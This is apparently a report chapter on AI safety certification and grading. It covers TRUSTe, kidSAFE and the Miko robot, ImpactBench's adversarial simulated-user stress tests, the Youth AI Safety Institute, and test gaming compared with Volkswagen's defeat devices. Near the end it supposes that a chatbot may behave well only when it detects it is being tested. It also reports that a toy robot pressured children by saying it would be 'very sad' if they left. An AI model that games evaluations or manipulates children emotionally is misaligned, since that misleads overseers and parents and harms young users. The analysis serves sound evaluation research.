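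In the strongest part of its reply, which concerned what SiteAdvisor measured, TRUSTe said that SiteAdvisor was not an authority on privacy. TRUSTe's seal promised only that a site disclosed how it used personal data, offered informed choice and followed its privacy policy. A site could meet those conditions and still send its users excessive email, so the study does not show that TRUSTe failed to enforce its own rules.

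But this defence does not fully explain the result. If the seal had nothing to do with junk email and spyware, sites with and without it should have failed SiteAdvisor's tests equally often, giving a likelihood ratio of 1. Certified sites failed more often, and the ratio was 0.45. Either operators of worse sites were keener to get the seal, or some feature of TRUSTe's members that Edelman's controls missed made them fail more often. Edelman also cites LaRose and Rifon, who scored the privacy policies of 200 sites by hand and found that certified sites allowed themselves more invasive data collection than uncertified ones, a matter the seal does cover. By contrast, Jamal and colleagues found that seals mostly delivered what was promised, though they looked at only 34 well-known sites.

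Whatever TRUSTe promised companies, it promised visitors very little. Its terms and conditions prohibited users from relying on its certifications.

### How a poor seal stays in business

TRUSTe was nearly ten years old when Edelman drafted the study, and it showed no sign of disappearing. Yet we would expect visitors to learn to ignore a seal that is no evidence of quality, and companies to then stop paying for it.

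One explanation is that buyers learn slowly. Edelman modelled a certifier that starts with high standards, builds a good reputation and then lowers its standards to gain more clients. Suppose that companies' quality is spread evenly from 0 to 1, and that buyers trust a seal as long as they think every holder scores at least 0.6. The certifier at first approves only companies that score 0.8 or more, then drops the threshold to 0.4, which triples its clients. Each year buyers update their estimate of the minimum score, giving 90% of the weight to their previous estimate and 10% to the true minimum. Their estimate falls from 0.80 to 0.76 in the first year and does not drop below 0.6 until the seventh. A certifier that cares mostly about the next few years will therefore lower its standards.

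Edelman notes that users find it hard to trace a bad experience back to a particular site and its seal, especially when the harm comes later. Parents rarely see their children's chatbot conversations, so they may be even slower to make that connection.

Slow learning explains how a seal can become less informative, but not how it can become evidence of danger. Even after the threshold falls to 0.4, companies with the seal are still better on average than the rest. For the seal to indicate danger, good companies must go without it, as the well-known companion app did. Edelman's second explanation is that if new and naive users keep arriving, the seal is profitable for companies that depend on them, while companies with experienced customers or a strong reputation have less use for it. There was some evidence that seals were profitable. Baye and Morgan, whom Edelman cites, found that merchants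 with seals on price-comparison sites could charge more without losing customers.

Microsoft and eBay displayed the TRUSTe seal although both were already well known. Edelman suggests that TRUSTe's founding companies had a political motive, because they preferred private certification to the federal privacy rules that regulators were threatening. Their participation gave the seal a good reputation, which later benefited less careful companies.

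A certifier may also choose to tell buyers very little. Lizzeri (1999), in *Information revelation and certification intermediaries*, studied a certifier that observes quality perfectly and decides how much to reveal. Under certain conditions, a certifier with no competitors does best by revealing only whether a product meets some minimal standard.

Suppose again that quality is spread evenly from 0 to 1 and that buyers pay what they expect a product to be worth. If the certifier publishes exact scores, a seller will pay up to its own score. The most profitable flat fee is then 0.5, which half of the sellers will pay, so the certifier earns an average of 0.25 per seller in the market. If it instead approves everyone who applies, buyers treat a product without the seal as worthless and pay 0.5, the average quality, for one with it. Every seller will then pay almost 0.5 for the seal, which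 nearly doubles the certifier's income even though buyers learn nothing about quality.

TRUSTe was never that powerful, since fewer than one in 500 sites in Edelman's sample carried its seal and visitors did not avoid the others. But its standards were very low at first, requiring only that a site have a privacy policy, whatever the policy said.

Later theory extends and limits Lizzeri's result. *Test Design and Minimum Standards* finds that pass-or-fail certificates are likely to dominate when sellers choose what information to provide, and that a public authority could improve matters by raising the standard. *Opacity and Honest Certification* (2013) points out that Lizzeri took quality as fixed. If sellers can choose their quality, a certifier has to reveal something, because otherwise no seller has a reason to invest in a better product. AI companies fit this assumption better, since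 they can retrain a model or add safeguards. Lizzeri also showed that competition between certifiers can lead to full disclosure.

### The missed annual reviews

In November 2014, TRUSTe agreed to settle Federal Trade Commission (FTC) charges that it had deceived consumers. The FTC alleged that TRUSTe had told the public it did a yearly review of every company with its seal, but had skipped the review more than 1,000 times between 2006 and January 2013. It also alleged that TRUSTe had let clients keep describing it as a non-profit after it became a for-profit company in 2008.

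If TRUSTe's membership stayed near its 2006 level, it should have done roughly 10,000 reviews over that period and missed about one in ten. TRUSTe began skipping reviews in the same year that its blog post defended its monitoring, and visitors to a website could not have known that its review had been skipped.

TRUSTe paid $200,000, less than $200 for each missed review. The FTC's final order, approved after a public comment period, prohibited TRUSTe from misrepresenting its certification process. It also required TRUSTe to report in more detail on its work certifying companies under the federal children's privacy law, and to keep records of that work for ten years. The order set no minimum quality for the sites TRUSTe approved.

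### AI seals that examine governance

TrustArc, formerly TRUSTe, sells an AI seal called the TRUSTe Responsible AI Certification. TrustArc (2024) announced it as the first to focus "explicitly on data protection and privacy". The early clients it named, such as Dun & Bradstreet and ZoomInfo, sell data and software mainly to other companies.

An applicant for TrustArc's AI seal goes through an assessment, receives a report on where it falls short, fixes the gaps, and gets the seal and a letter of attestation. TrustArc then carries out annual reviews. *Responsible AI Certification*, the scheme's web page, lists seven "pillars", including "Safe" and "Valid and Reliable". An assessor could ask for test results under either, but the process the page describes consists of assessment tasks and supporting documents, and TrustArc says the seal signifies commitment to AI governance and responsible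 data practices. On that description, the certification examines governance rather than model behaviour. A parent who saw the seal on a homework chatbot would learn something about how the company manages data, but little about how the chatbot replies to a child who mentions self-harm.

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is an international standard for how an organisation manages its AI work. A certificate means that an auditor found the required policies, responsibilities and controls in place. A company might follow a procedure for testing its chatbot's crisis responses every month and record each bad result, while the chatbot remained unsafe.

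Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the AI Trust Gap*, compared ISO/IEC 42001 with nine other instruments for governing AI. They rated it strong on assurance and on coverage of a system's lifecycle, but gave it the lowest rating on real-world impact and on producing a signal buyers can use. They write that a system could meet every requirement of the standard and still deliver no measurable benefit to its users. They argue for a new kind of independent certification, so they have a reason to stress what existing schemes lack. But their description of ISO/IEC 42001 is hard to dispute, because the standard is explicitly about management.

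Companies with good governance may still behave better. A company that keeps records and assigns responsibility could well catch problems earlier than one that does neither, and an audit that takes months of work may deter careless applicants. If so, careful companies would be more likely than careless ones to hold the certificate (a likelihood ratio above 1), even though the audit doesn't test the product. The audit alone can't show whether this is true, just as TRUSTe's rules couldn't show that its members were worse than average.

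*Responsible AI for Children* (2026), a brochure from the engineering association IEEE, describes a newer certification that focuses more on the product itself. The assessment covers governance, risk analysis, age checks, testing, monitoring and updates. The brochure does not give the number of test conversations a product must pass.

### The Miko robot and its kidSAFE seal

Miko 3 is a small robot with a touchscreen that talks with children aged five to ten. It carries a seal from kidSAFE, a private American programme for children's websites, apps and connected toys. Four of the programme's seals look similar but require very different amounts of checking.

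| kidSAFE seal | What the company does before posting it | What the seal covers |
|---|---|---|
| LISTED | Signs up and pays | A procedure for handling safety complaints |
| AI DEVELOPER | Signs up and pays | Attendance at seminars and a procedure for handling AI safety complaints |
| SAFE CERTIFIED | Pays, undergoes an audit review and fixes gaps | Safety of chat features, safety information, complaints, parental controls, and suitable content and advertising |
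| kidSAFE+ COPPA | Meets the basic safety rules and a further set of privacy rules | The basic safety rules and US children's privacy law |

kidSAFE offers the LISTED seal to products that are "not yet ready to be tested for certification", among others. For the AI DEVELOPER seal, the steps that kidSAFE lists are to pay, post the seal and then attend the seminars. It describes this seal as a demonstration of the developer's commitment to safe, ethical and age-appropriate AI. Since no product test comes before the seal, it can be evidence of safety only if safer companies are more inclined to buy it, and the theory of adverse selection gives some reason to expect the opposite. The SAFE CERTIFIED seal, which is also open to AI toys and chatbots, does require what kidSAFE calls an "audit review".

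Miko has the most demanding of the four, the kidSAFE+ COPPA seal. COPPA is the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act, which limits how online services collect data from children under 13. The FTC has approved kidSAFE as a "safe harbor", which means it treats companies that meet the programme's requirements as complying with its COPPA rules (*FTC approves kidSAFE as safe harbor program under COPPA*). The seal therefore has legal weight on privacy, but not on what a toy says.

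Miko has cited its kidSAFE seal as evidence of both safety and privacy. In late 2025, when researchers from the consumer group PIRG told a Miko 3 robot that they were going to stop playing, it said it would feel "very sad" if they left. According to the AI Incident Database, the company responded that it prioritised children's safety and that its products were kidSAFE+ COPPA certified. In a press release that December, Miko (2025) said the seal confirmed that its robots were "safe and privacy-compliant AI toys". The release also quoted kidSAFE's founder, Shai Samet, applauding Miko for building in age-appropriate safety and privacy controls. A parent could reasonably conclude from these statements that kidSAFE had checked the robot's conversations.

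Outside tests of behaviour were less reassuring. Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2026) covered Miko 3 and two other AI toys, Grem and Bondu, and judged 27% of their responses unsuitable for children. Unsuitable content included self-harm, drugs and risky advice. The 27% combines all three toys, so Miko's own rate may have been higher or lower.

A problem then emerged in the area that the seal covers. In February 2026, staff of the US senators Marsha Blackburn and Richard Blumenthal captured the network traffic of a Miko 3. They found what appeared to be all of the toy's spoken responses in a store that anyone could download from, including thousands of conversations going back to December. The recordings held only Miko's side, but often included children's names and details of what they had discussed, according to 700WLW's *AI Toy Maker Reportedly Exposed Thousands Of Responses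 To Children* (2026). Miko's chief executive denied that there had been a breach. Senator Blumenthal's office said the company took the files down after it received the senators' letter.

Miko had cited kidSAFE when the senators first asked about its compliance with COPPA. In the letter published by Senator Blackburn's office (2026), they now asked, "What testing did kidSAFE do of Miko's devices prior to certification?" The seal doesn't show what testing was done. Miko's press release said that kidSAFE "reviews and tests" products, which could mean anything from reading a privacy policy to capturing a robot's network traffic. The difference matters because a company can have a proper consent form for parents and still leave its recordings open to the public.

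Amazon removed AI toys from Miko, Curio and other makers in early December 2026, after more than 150 organisations and experts had asked it and eBay to do so. Miko again cited its kidSAFE seal in response, along with its own benchmarks and PIRG's new report, which it said had named Miko as the platform with the most consistent safety guardrails. Giella (2026) reports in *Amazon pulls AI toys over child safety concerns* that PIRG's researchers had seen improvement, because the robot protested less often when they ended a conversation. The robot had the same seal before and after the change, so a parent who relied on the seal would have missed both the problem and the improvement.

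Miko is only one company, and it may be unusually well known and so more closely scrutinized, so its troubles cannot show whether kidSAFE's members are better or worse than other toy makers. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) cites Edelman's findings as a warning that certifiers of AI agents could be incompetent or captured by the industry, but it includes no new measurements. No study has yet measured adverse selection among AI seals.

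Such a study would be practical. kidSAFE publishes a directory of its members, and researchers could run the same test conversations on toys with and without a seal. Edelman needed hundreds of thousands of websites because only about one in 40 was bad. Failures are much more common among AI products, so a smaller sample would be enough. If 30% of products without a seal failed and 60% of those with one did, researchers could probably detect the difference with about 50 products of each kind.

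## How model behaviour is turned into a grade

TRUSTe graded only companies that applied, but a tester that chooses the products itself avoids that kind of self-selection. In October 2026, researchers at the MIT Media Lab, the University of Southern California, the University of California, Berkeley and several other institutions published grades for ten AI models whose makers had not applied for them. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026) describes the method in enough detail for a reader to trace a letter grade on the AI Nutrition Label to the conversations it is based on.

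### From a behaviour to a letter

Each metric in ImpactBench is a single observable behaviour that the team has marked as desirable or undesirable. A model passes a positive metric by showing a desirable behaviour, such as encouraging users to reason for themselves, and a negative metric by avoiding an undesirable one, such as calling the user by pet names. The 809 metrics, 460 positive and 349 negative, come from 26 benchmarks. Some of these benchmarks, such as KORA, already existed, and outside researchers submitted others. An AI model drafted each metric from its source, and the team's experts reviewed the drafts.

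Another AI model then wrote three scenarios for each metric and adapted each scenario for a teenager and for an adult. In one example from the paper, a learner cannot decide between a design course and a programming course and asks the chatbot to choose. The metric is whether the chatbot still invites the learner to weigh the options.

Claude Sonnet 5, an Anthropic model, plays the learner. Its instructions include a persona, a goal and a hidden aim of making the tested model fail. At set points it must make a particular move, such as stressing that the enrolment deadline is close. Otherwise it responds to what the tested model writes. Software adds typing errors to its messages, and the conversation lasts at most six turns.

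GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, then reads the whole transcript as the judge. It receives the definition of the behaviour, but not whether the team considers that behaviour good or bad, and returns a yes or no with a short reason. If the tested model only compared the two courses, the answer should be no, because it gave the learner an analysis without inviting them to do one.

The test ran six conversations for each of 809 metrics on each of ten models, for a total of 48,540 conversations. Models showed the desirable behaviour in 68.7% of the conversations that tested for one (the positive metrics) and avoided the undesirable behaviour in 53.1% of those that tested for one (the negative metrics). The two sets of metrics test different things, so these figures do not prove that avoiding harm is harder than being helpful. The negative metrics separate the models better, with 39 points between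 the best and worst models, compared with 16 on the positive metrics.

All ten models did badly at supporting learning. In one conversation, a simulated university student with a deadline asked Claude Sonnet 5 for a thesis and an outline. The model first asked for the student's own ideas. When the student pressed, it supplied the thesis, the outline and a complete essay that it described as "ready to paste in". It later refused to invent citations.

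The label turns pass rates into letters. A sample in the paper compares two models, and these are some of its lines:

| Line on the label | GPT-5.6 Luna | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Overall impact | B- (0.71) | C+ (0.69) |
| Avoids toxicity | B+ | C |
| Avoids sexual and intimate behaviour | B | A |
| Avoids unsafe advice | B | C+ |
| Promotes agency | D- | D- |
| Promotes learning and skill development | F | D- |

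Each model's overall score matches the share of all 4,854 conversations it passed, with positive and negative metrics counted together. Luna passed about 109 more than Sonnet, which was enough for a higher letter grade. The last line is more useful to a parent looking for a homework helper, and there Sonnet ranks above Luna.

### How reliable is the judge?

Luna judged its own conversations as well as the other models', and ranked second of the ten on both kinds of metric. Claude Sonnet 5, which simulated the users, was also one of the ten. Both may simply be good models, but a judge may also give higher scores to answers that resemble its own. Rejudging a sample with another company's model would be an easy way to check.

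The team checked the judge in two other ways. First, it had Luna judge the same 240 conversations three times, with identical transcripts and instructions. Luna gave the same verdict all three times in 82.5% of the conversations and changed its verdict at least once in the other 42. Second, ten of the project's own experts assessed a sample of verdicts. They agreed with 80.5%, disagreed with 6.9% and were unsure about the rest.

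A panel of 19 outside experts then reviewed conversations on 18 of the metrics. The judge matched the majority of the experts in 83.3% of cases. Some agreement would happen by luck, and Cohen's kappa is a standard measure that corrects for this. It is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. If chance alone would produce agreement half the time, the result is:

(0.833 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) ≈ 0.667

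This is the value that Archiwaranguprok and colleagues report, and researchers usually regard it as substantial agreement.

The experts agreed less well with one another. On four metrics, four or five of them rated the same nine conversations as pass, borderline or fail. Two experts chose the same rating about 70% of the time on whether a model had suggested breaks or limits, but only 44% of the time on whether it had guided a learner step by step. The 44% is little better than chance (0.12 on a chance-corrected scale where 1 is perfect agreement). The sample was small and came from an earlier set of models. But the models also got their worst grades on learning, so some of those grades rest on a criterion that experts apply quite differently.

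More careful rating might not resolve the disagreement, because some of it was about what good behaviour is. Reviewers pointed out that giving a learner step-by-step instructions differs from supporting the learner's reasoning, and they questioned whether feeling close to an AI is always harmful. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues cite a 2026 study of mental-health testing in which Jafari Meimandi and others attribute such disagreement to experts' different professional experience and argue against averaging it away.

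The judge's errors also limit how rare a failure the benchmark can measure. Suppose the judge misreads 7% of failing transcripts and 7% of passing ones. A model that never fails will seem to fail in 7% of conversations, and one that fails in 1% will seem to fail in about 8%. The judge's mistakes would hide the difference between them, however many conversations the team ran. To measure rare failures, people would have to read every transcript the judge marked as a failure and a good sample of the rest.

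### Six passes out of six

Even with a perfect judge, each metric rests on only six conversations per model. Suppose a model fails some metric in a share p of conversations, and that the conversations are independent of each other. It passes any one of them with probability 1 − p, and all six with probability (1 − p)⁶. To find the highest failure rate that is still plausible after six passes, statisticians look for the p at which such a clean record would happen only 5% of the time:

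(1 − p)⁶ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/6) ≈ 0.39

At 95% confidence, a model with a perfect record could therefore still fail in up to 39% of such conversations.

The same reasoning works for any number of conversations, n. Taking logarithms of (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is very close to −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so:

p ≈ 3/n

This is the rule of three, under which the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n after n trials without a failure. The approximation is poor for six conversations, where it gives 50%, but good for a hundred or more. The last column of the table applies each upper limit to a chatbot that holds ten million conversations of the kind tested each day.

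| Conversations, all passed | Highest plausible failure rate | Rule of three | Failures a day at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 39% | 50% | 3.9 million |
| 60 | 4.9% | 5% | 490,000 |
| 300 | 0.99% | 1% | 99,000 |
| 4,854 | 0.062% | 0.062% | 6,200 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 0.01% | 1,000 |

A tester would need about 30,000 conversations without a failure to rule out a failure rate above 1 in 10,000 for one behaviour, and that rate would still allow a thousand failures a day. Doing this for all 809 metrics would take about 24 million conversations per model, 5,000 times as many as ImpactBench ran. No public benchmark is likely to do that. A tester could more reasonably run 30,000 conversations for each of the few behaviours that might lead to someone's death.

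The six conversations are also not fully independent, because they cover three situations, each with a teenage and an adult version. If both versions always gave the same result, there would in effect be only three trials, and the upper limit would rise from 39% to 63%.

A clean record is still some evidence of safety. If a safe model fails in 5% of conversations on some metric and an unsafe one fails in 20%, the safe model will pass all six conversations about 74% of the time and the unsafe one about 26% of the time, a likelihood ratio of 2.8. Thirty passes out of thirty would be far stronger evidence, with a ratio of about 170. But the safe model would achieve that only about one time in five, so a longer test has to allow a few failures.

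Some of the findings that reporters and parents are most likely to remember are based on few conversations. Models were 26.7 percentage points less likely to offer teenagers small steps to try themselves than to offer them to adults. Three situations and ten models gave 30 conversations for each age group, so the gap amounts to eight conversations. This difference may well be real, but it could also come from something particular to those three situations.

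### What an average repairs and what it hides

Averaging over many metrics greatly reduces this uncertainty, because luck on one metric tends to cancel out luck on another and an overall score draws on 4,854 conversations. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues report that the ten models averaged 68.7% on the positive metrics, with a 95% interval of 66.2% to 71.0%. To calculate the interval, they recomputed the average 10,000 times, each time using metrics drawn at random from their own list, with repeats allowed.

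A simpler calculation that treated all 27,600 conversations behind the 68.7% as independent would have understated the uncertainty, giving a margin of about half a point either way. The interval's actual margin is over four times as wide because conversations that test the same metric tend to turn out alike. The interval still leaves out some uncertainty, since the team did not rerun the conversations or the judging for each of the 10,000 draws.

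Even a precise average can leave out what a buyer needs to know, so a novelist and a worried parent should not choose a model by the same score. GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, ranked ninth of ten on positive metrics overall but first on the benchmark for creative support.

A simple average also doesn't account for severity, so a misplaced pet name counts as much as dangerous advice to someone in crisis. A model that failed all six conversations on one metric would lose about an eighth of a percentage point from its overall score, however serious the failures were. Readers can't tell from a B- whether the model had minor faults throughout or one terrible fault.

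The average also depends on how many metrics each source contributed. Two of the 26 benchmarks, KORA and a Stanford taxonomy of chatbot harms, supply just over half of the negative metrics, so the team also calculated the results with every benchmark weighted equally. Sonnet then overtook Luna on avoiding harm, by 59.3% to 58.5%, while Luna stayed ahead on desirable behaviour, by 72.3% to 71.5%. The average of the two rates is 65.4% for both models. The difference between a B- and a C+ on the sample label therefore came from the choice of weights, and no choice is obviously right.

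ImpactBench deals with the limits of a single grade better than most graded labels. It lists separate behaviours on their own lines below the overall grade, and readers can click through to each metric and transcript. The MIT Media Lab warns on the project's home page that "a single score never tells the whole story", but the label still has one at the top, where a hurried shopper will look first.

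### Do benchmarks measure what their names suggest?

A model could pass every test conversation for a label line called "Avoids unsafe advice" and still give a kind of unsafe advice that the test didn't include. *Validity*, a textbook chapter from Stanford AIMS Lab, explains that a benchmark score measures performance on particular test items, but people use it to make claims about a hidden property such as safety. Validity is the extent to which the evidence supports that use. Adding more conversations of the same kind makes the score more precise but does not improve its validity.

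*Measuring what Matters* (Bean et al., 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks from leading conferences in machine learning and language processing. According to a summary by Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, nearly all had some weakness in validity, 21.7% did not define what they were meant to measure, and only 16.0% included any statistical testing. The review covered benchmarks of every kind and gives no separate figure for safety. There is little reason to expect safety benchmarks to do better, since harm is harder to define than a correct solution to an equation.

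Some of the ImpactBench researchers gathered more direct evidence in a 2025 study that simulated users at risk of conditions such as psychosis and anorexia. According to the MIT Media Lab, models that passed conventional safety evaluations still made things worse for users in most of the high-risk scenarios. This may be partly because many benchmarks score a single reply. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues cite work by Laban and others in which 15 models did about 39% worse on ordinary tasks when their instructions arrived over several messages instead of one. That study was not about safety, but it suggests that a good first reply is weak evidence that later replies will be good.

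ImpactBench uses whole conversations for this reason, and it defines every metric. Even so, its outside experts judged the example conversations an adequate test of the metric in only 20 of 33 assessments. They were uncertain in ten and found the conversations inadequate in three.

Three of its results show that an area's name can suggest something its metrics don't measure. The models did best in Privacy & Security, for example. The metrics there test whether a model's answers protect people's privacy, such as by refusing to help with a violation. They don't cover what the company does with users' data, so a model could score well even if its maker kept every conversation forever.

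All ten models scored zero on the negative metrics of a benchmark about intruding on users' plans. Every model may have this fault, but the team says it needs to check its definitions and the judge's verdicts before concluding that.

On the positive metrics of a financial advice benchmark, the usual order of the models was largely reversed. Gemma 4 31B and GLM-5.2, which ranked near the bottom overall, each passed 34 of 54 conversations, while GPT-5.6 Terra, which ranked first overall, passed 29. Weaker models might give better financial guidance, but the metrics might also reward something else, or the five-conversation gap might be luck.

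A model that passes a metric on supporting users' independence has behaved in a way that experts think will help. Nobody has yet shown that its users become more independent, and Archiwaranguprok and colleagues say that they measure the model's behaviour and not its effects on users.

### A stress test of a model

The 53.1% pass rate on negative metrics comes from conversations in which simulated users were trying to cause failures. The project's experts judged that these users put significant or extreme pressure on the model in 71% of a sample of conversations. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues say that their failure rates are not estimates of how often the behaviours occur in ordinary use.

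To estimate that, one would also need to know how often the situation arises:

failures per conversation = share of conversations with the situation × failure rate in that situation

Suppose that one conversation in 2,000 involves a teenager pressing for advice on extreme dieting, and that a model gives harmful advice in 20% of them. The overall failure rate is then 1 in 10,000, which would take 30,000 random conversations to rule out. A stress test could find the problem in a few dozen conversations because it creates the situation on purpose. Stress tests are therefore an efficient way to discover failures and compare models, but they cannot show how often the situation arises in real use. Only the company is likely to know that, because it has the records of real conversations.

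The second limit, which matters more to a buyer, is that the ImpactBench team tested models through their APIs, the connections that software developers use to build on them. A finished product adds the deployer's instructions, a memory of earlier conversations, filters, age settings and an interface. Even a small part of that set-up can matter a lot. Telling models a child's age raised their KORA scores by an average of 26 points. The ImpactBench team could not test the learning and child-focused modes of some products because they are not available through public APIs. The team cites a 2026 paper by Wang and colleagues, *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*.

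The label can therefore make a product look worse or better than it is. A homework app might have instructions that make GPT-5.6 Luna a patient tutor, and the model's F for learning would then be unfair to the app. Another app might tell the same model to be an affectionate friend, and the model's B for avoiding sexual and intimate behaviour would then be too generous. Both apps could truthfully tell parents which model they use and what grade it received. The consumer page, MIT Media Lab's *AI Nutrition Label*, includes a note that scores are "not a prediction for every person or conversation", but the note does not mention products built on the model. The team also could not be sure that models behaved under test as they would with real users.

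### Rating the whole product

Researchers at the Youth AI Safety Institute list every product feature that needs testing, write a test plan for that product and, where possible, switch on the age protections in their test accounts. They can therefore find failures that no test of the model alone would detect. For example, ChatGPT for Teens is supposed to notify parents of dangerous conversations. The institute reports that its testers received no alerts when they explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent.

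The Institute also combines its findings differently. It rates the product on eight principles, such as keeping children safe, supporting human connection and using data responsibly. Within these it tests for "Red Lines", which are severe harms such as encouraging suicide or disordered eating. It estimates the severity and likelihood of each harm it finds, then uses a table to convert the two into a risk level. A negligible harm that is expected to happen counts only as Low risk. A severe harm counts as High risk even if it is unlikely, and as Unacceptable if it is more likely but still infrequent.

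The Youth AI Safety Institute does not average results into its overall rating, because it does not want strengths in some areas to offset "failures in life-or-death ones". ChatGPT for Teens reliably refused explicit sexual roleplay, but it failed on three of the five Red Lines and received the worst rating, according to Bot Mutiny's *Common Sense Rates ChatGPT for Teens an Unacceptable Risk* (2026), which quotes the assessment via TechCrunch. Under a simple average like ImpactBench's, the same failures might have lowered its score by a few points.

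This approach depends heavily on judgement. The Institute's table uses words such as "infrequent" and "occasional" without attaching numbers to them, and a product's rating can depend on which word the reviewers choose. The Institute acknowledges this, saying that its ratings are not "the mechanical output of a formula". But its account of the method includes no check of whether a second team would reach the same rating. Such a check would be useful because experts can disagree, as the ImpactBench experts did about step-by-step teaching.

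Funding could bias both projects. AI companies, including some whose products the Institute rates, help to fund it, though it says it keeps full editorial control. Google.org, Google's charitable arm, supports ImpactBench, which tested two Google models. These ranked sixth and eighth of the ten on positive metrics, so there is no obvious sign of favour. Unlike TRUSTe, neither project depends on fees from applicants, and the Institute publishes its assessment whether or not the company cooperates.

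Common Sense Media's *AI Toys* (January 2026) is an expert review of Miko 3, Grem and Bondu. Researchers used accounts for children aged 6 to 13 and talked to the toys aloud, both asking set questions and playing freely. They also read the privacy policies and tried the parental controls. They rated the toys Unacceptable overall and on six of the eight principles. For the other two, they rated data use High risk and fairness Moderate.

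Many of the researchers' findings depended on having the toy in the room. The toys misheard people, responded to background noise and froze mid-sentence. The web version of Common Sense Media's *AI Toys* adds that "real-time" warnings reached parents late and that the transcripts available to parents were missing words. A parent who checks the transcripts every evening could therefore miss part of a conversation.

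The numbers are less convincing. Neither the key findings nor the description of the method gives the number of responses behind the 27% that the researchers judged unsuitable. The margin of error would be about nine points either way with 100 responses and under three with 1,000. The assessment also contrasts the 27% with a survey in which only 4% of parents whose children use AI toys said that a toy had said something inappropriate, and concludes that the actual rate is much higher. But the 27% is a share of responses, many of them to questions that testers chose to probe the toy, while the 4% is a share of families. A third of the parents said they weren't sure, which is probably the more useful result because it confirms how little of these conversations parents hear.

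The verdict also includes a view about childhood. Common Sense Media advises against AI toys for children aged five and under, partly because the toys take time away from people and hands-on play. Better answers from the toy would not address that concern. Many parents share it, and 56% of those surveyed did not want an AI toy to be a companion. Parents who don't share it need the test results separately from the advice, but the single rating "Unacceptable" combines them. Like the 27% figure, the rating also covers all three toys together, so it can't help a family choose the safest one.

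## When products behave differently under test

A chatbot's safety grade can rise for three reasons, and the label looks the same for all of them. The company may have made the chatbot safer, which is what the label is meant to reward. It may have tuned the chatbot to the test, so that it does better on the test's questions but not on others. Or the chatbot may behave well only when something in the conversation reveals that it is being tested.

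Tuning a product for the test is often cheaper than improving it, and a company has more reason to do so once customers care about the grade. *Who Benefits When Firms Game Corrective Policies?* (Reynaert and Sallee, 2019) connects this to Goodhart's law: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

Tuning chatbots to a test can make a safety seal much less informative. The strict certifier in the earlier example gave its seal to 75% of safe chatbots and 5% of unsafe ones, a likelihood ratio of 15. Suppose the test becomes public, and half of the unsafe chatbots that used to fail now pass because their makers have tuned them to it. The certifier is as careful as before, but 52.5% of unsafe chatbots now get the seal, and the likelihood ratio drops to about 1.4.

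### Fuel use in the laboratory and on the road

Cars provide the best long-run evidence of this problem, because researchers can compare a car's official figure with the fuel it burns on the road. In the European Union, the official figures for fuel use and carbon dioxide (CO2) come from a standard laboratory test, and buyers see them in the showroom. Since 2009, EU law has also limited the average official CO2 figure of each manufacturer's new cars, so manufacturers have a strong incentive to do well on the test.

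Díaz, Tietge and Dornoff (2026), in *On the way to 'real-world' CO2 values?*, compared cars' CO2 emissions on the road and in the laboratory for the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research group. Cars registered in 2001 emitted about 4% more on the road than in the laboratory, and cars registered in 2016 emitted around 37% more. A 2001 car rated at 5 litres per 100 kilometres would have burned about 5.2 litres on the road, and a 2016 car with the same rating would have burned nearly 6.9. An earlier ICCT estimate put the gap at around 42%, according to CleanTechnica's *ICCT* (2017).

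A gap does not have to mislead buyers. If every car used 20% more fuel than its rating, the ratings would still rank the cars correctly. The gap's growth is more suspicious, since driving habits are unlikely to have changed enough to explain it. The old test gave manufacturers a lot of freedom in preparing cars for the laboratory, and they learned to use it, mostly within the rules.

The EU began to replace the old test in 2017 with one closer to normal driving. The gap narrowed, and the ICCT first estimated it at about 8% under the new test, for cars registered in 2018. But it has started to grow again. Fuel meters inside the cars showed a gap of 18% for those registered in 2021 and 19% for 2023. Drivers who log their fuel on a German website reported a smaller gap of 11% to 12%, with a similar upward trend. Between 2018 and 2023, the official emissions of new cars, excluding zero-emission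 ones, fell by 16%, but Díaz and colleagues estimate that the cars' emissions on the road fell by only 1%.

The gap between official and actual emissions is largest for plug-in hybrids, which run on a battery for part of the time and petrol or diesel for the rest. Those registered in 2023 emitted about five times their official figure, mainly because the test assumes that owners drive on electricity much more than they do. A plug-in hybrid rated at 30 grams of CO2 per kilometre would therefore emit about 150 grams, while an ordinary car rated at 120 would emit about 143. A buyer who trusted the ratings would choose the hybrid, expecting it to emit a quarter as much as the ordinary car. This can happen without anyone cheating, and a chatbot test could go wrong in the same way if it assumed, for example, that teenagers always give their real age.

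### Who gains from gaming

In the full version of their study, published in 2021, Reynaert and Sallee found that buyers probably gain on balance when manufacturers game a car's fuel rating. Gaming the test is a cheaper way to meet the EU's limits than making cars more efficient, and competition passes some of the saving on to buyers as lower prices. In simulations based on the European market, this usually outweighed the loss from choosing the wrong car, even for buyers misled by the rating. The calculation covers only buyers, but the extra CO2 affects everyone.

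This reassuring result probably does not carry over to AI labels, because it depends on a strict policy that manufacturers would have to spend money to meet if they didn't game the test. Reynaert and Sallee report that gaming distorts buyers' choices about as much without such a policy. But manufacturers then have no large saving to pass on. A voluntary chatbot label sets no limit that a company must meet, so a gamed grade would mislead parents and give them little in return. If governments later attached legal duties to the grades, companies would have a stronger motive to game them. In the car simulations, the policy roughly tripled the profit a manufacturer could make by gaming when its rivals did not.

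### Volkswagen's defeat devices

Volkswagen went further than tuning and sold about 11 million diesel cars worldwide with software that could recognise a laboratory emissions test. The software turned the pollution controls fully on during the test and reduced them on the road, where some cars emitted up to 40 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides. Regulators call such software a defeat device. The US Environmental Protection Agency accused the company in September 2015, and Volkswagen pleaded guilty to criminal charges in 2017.

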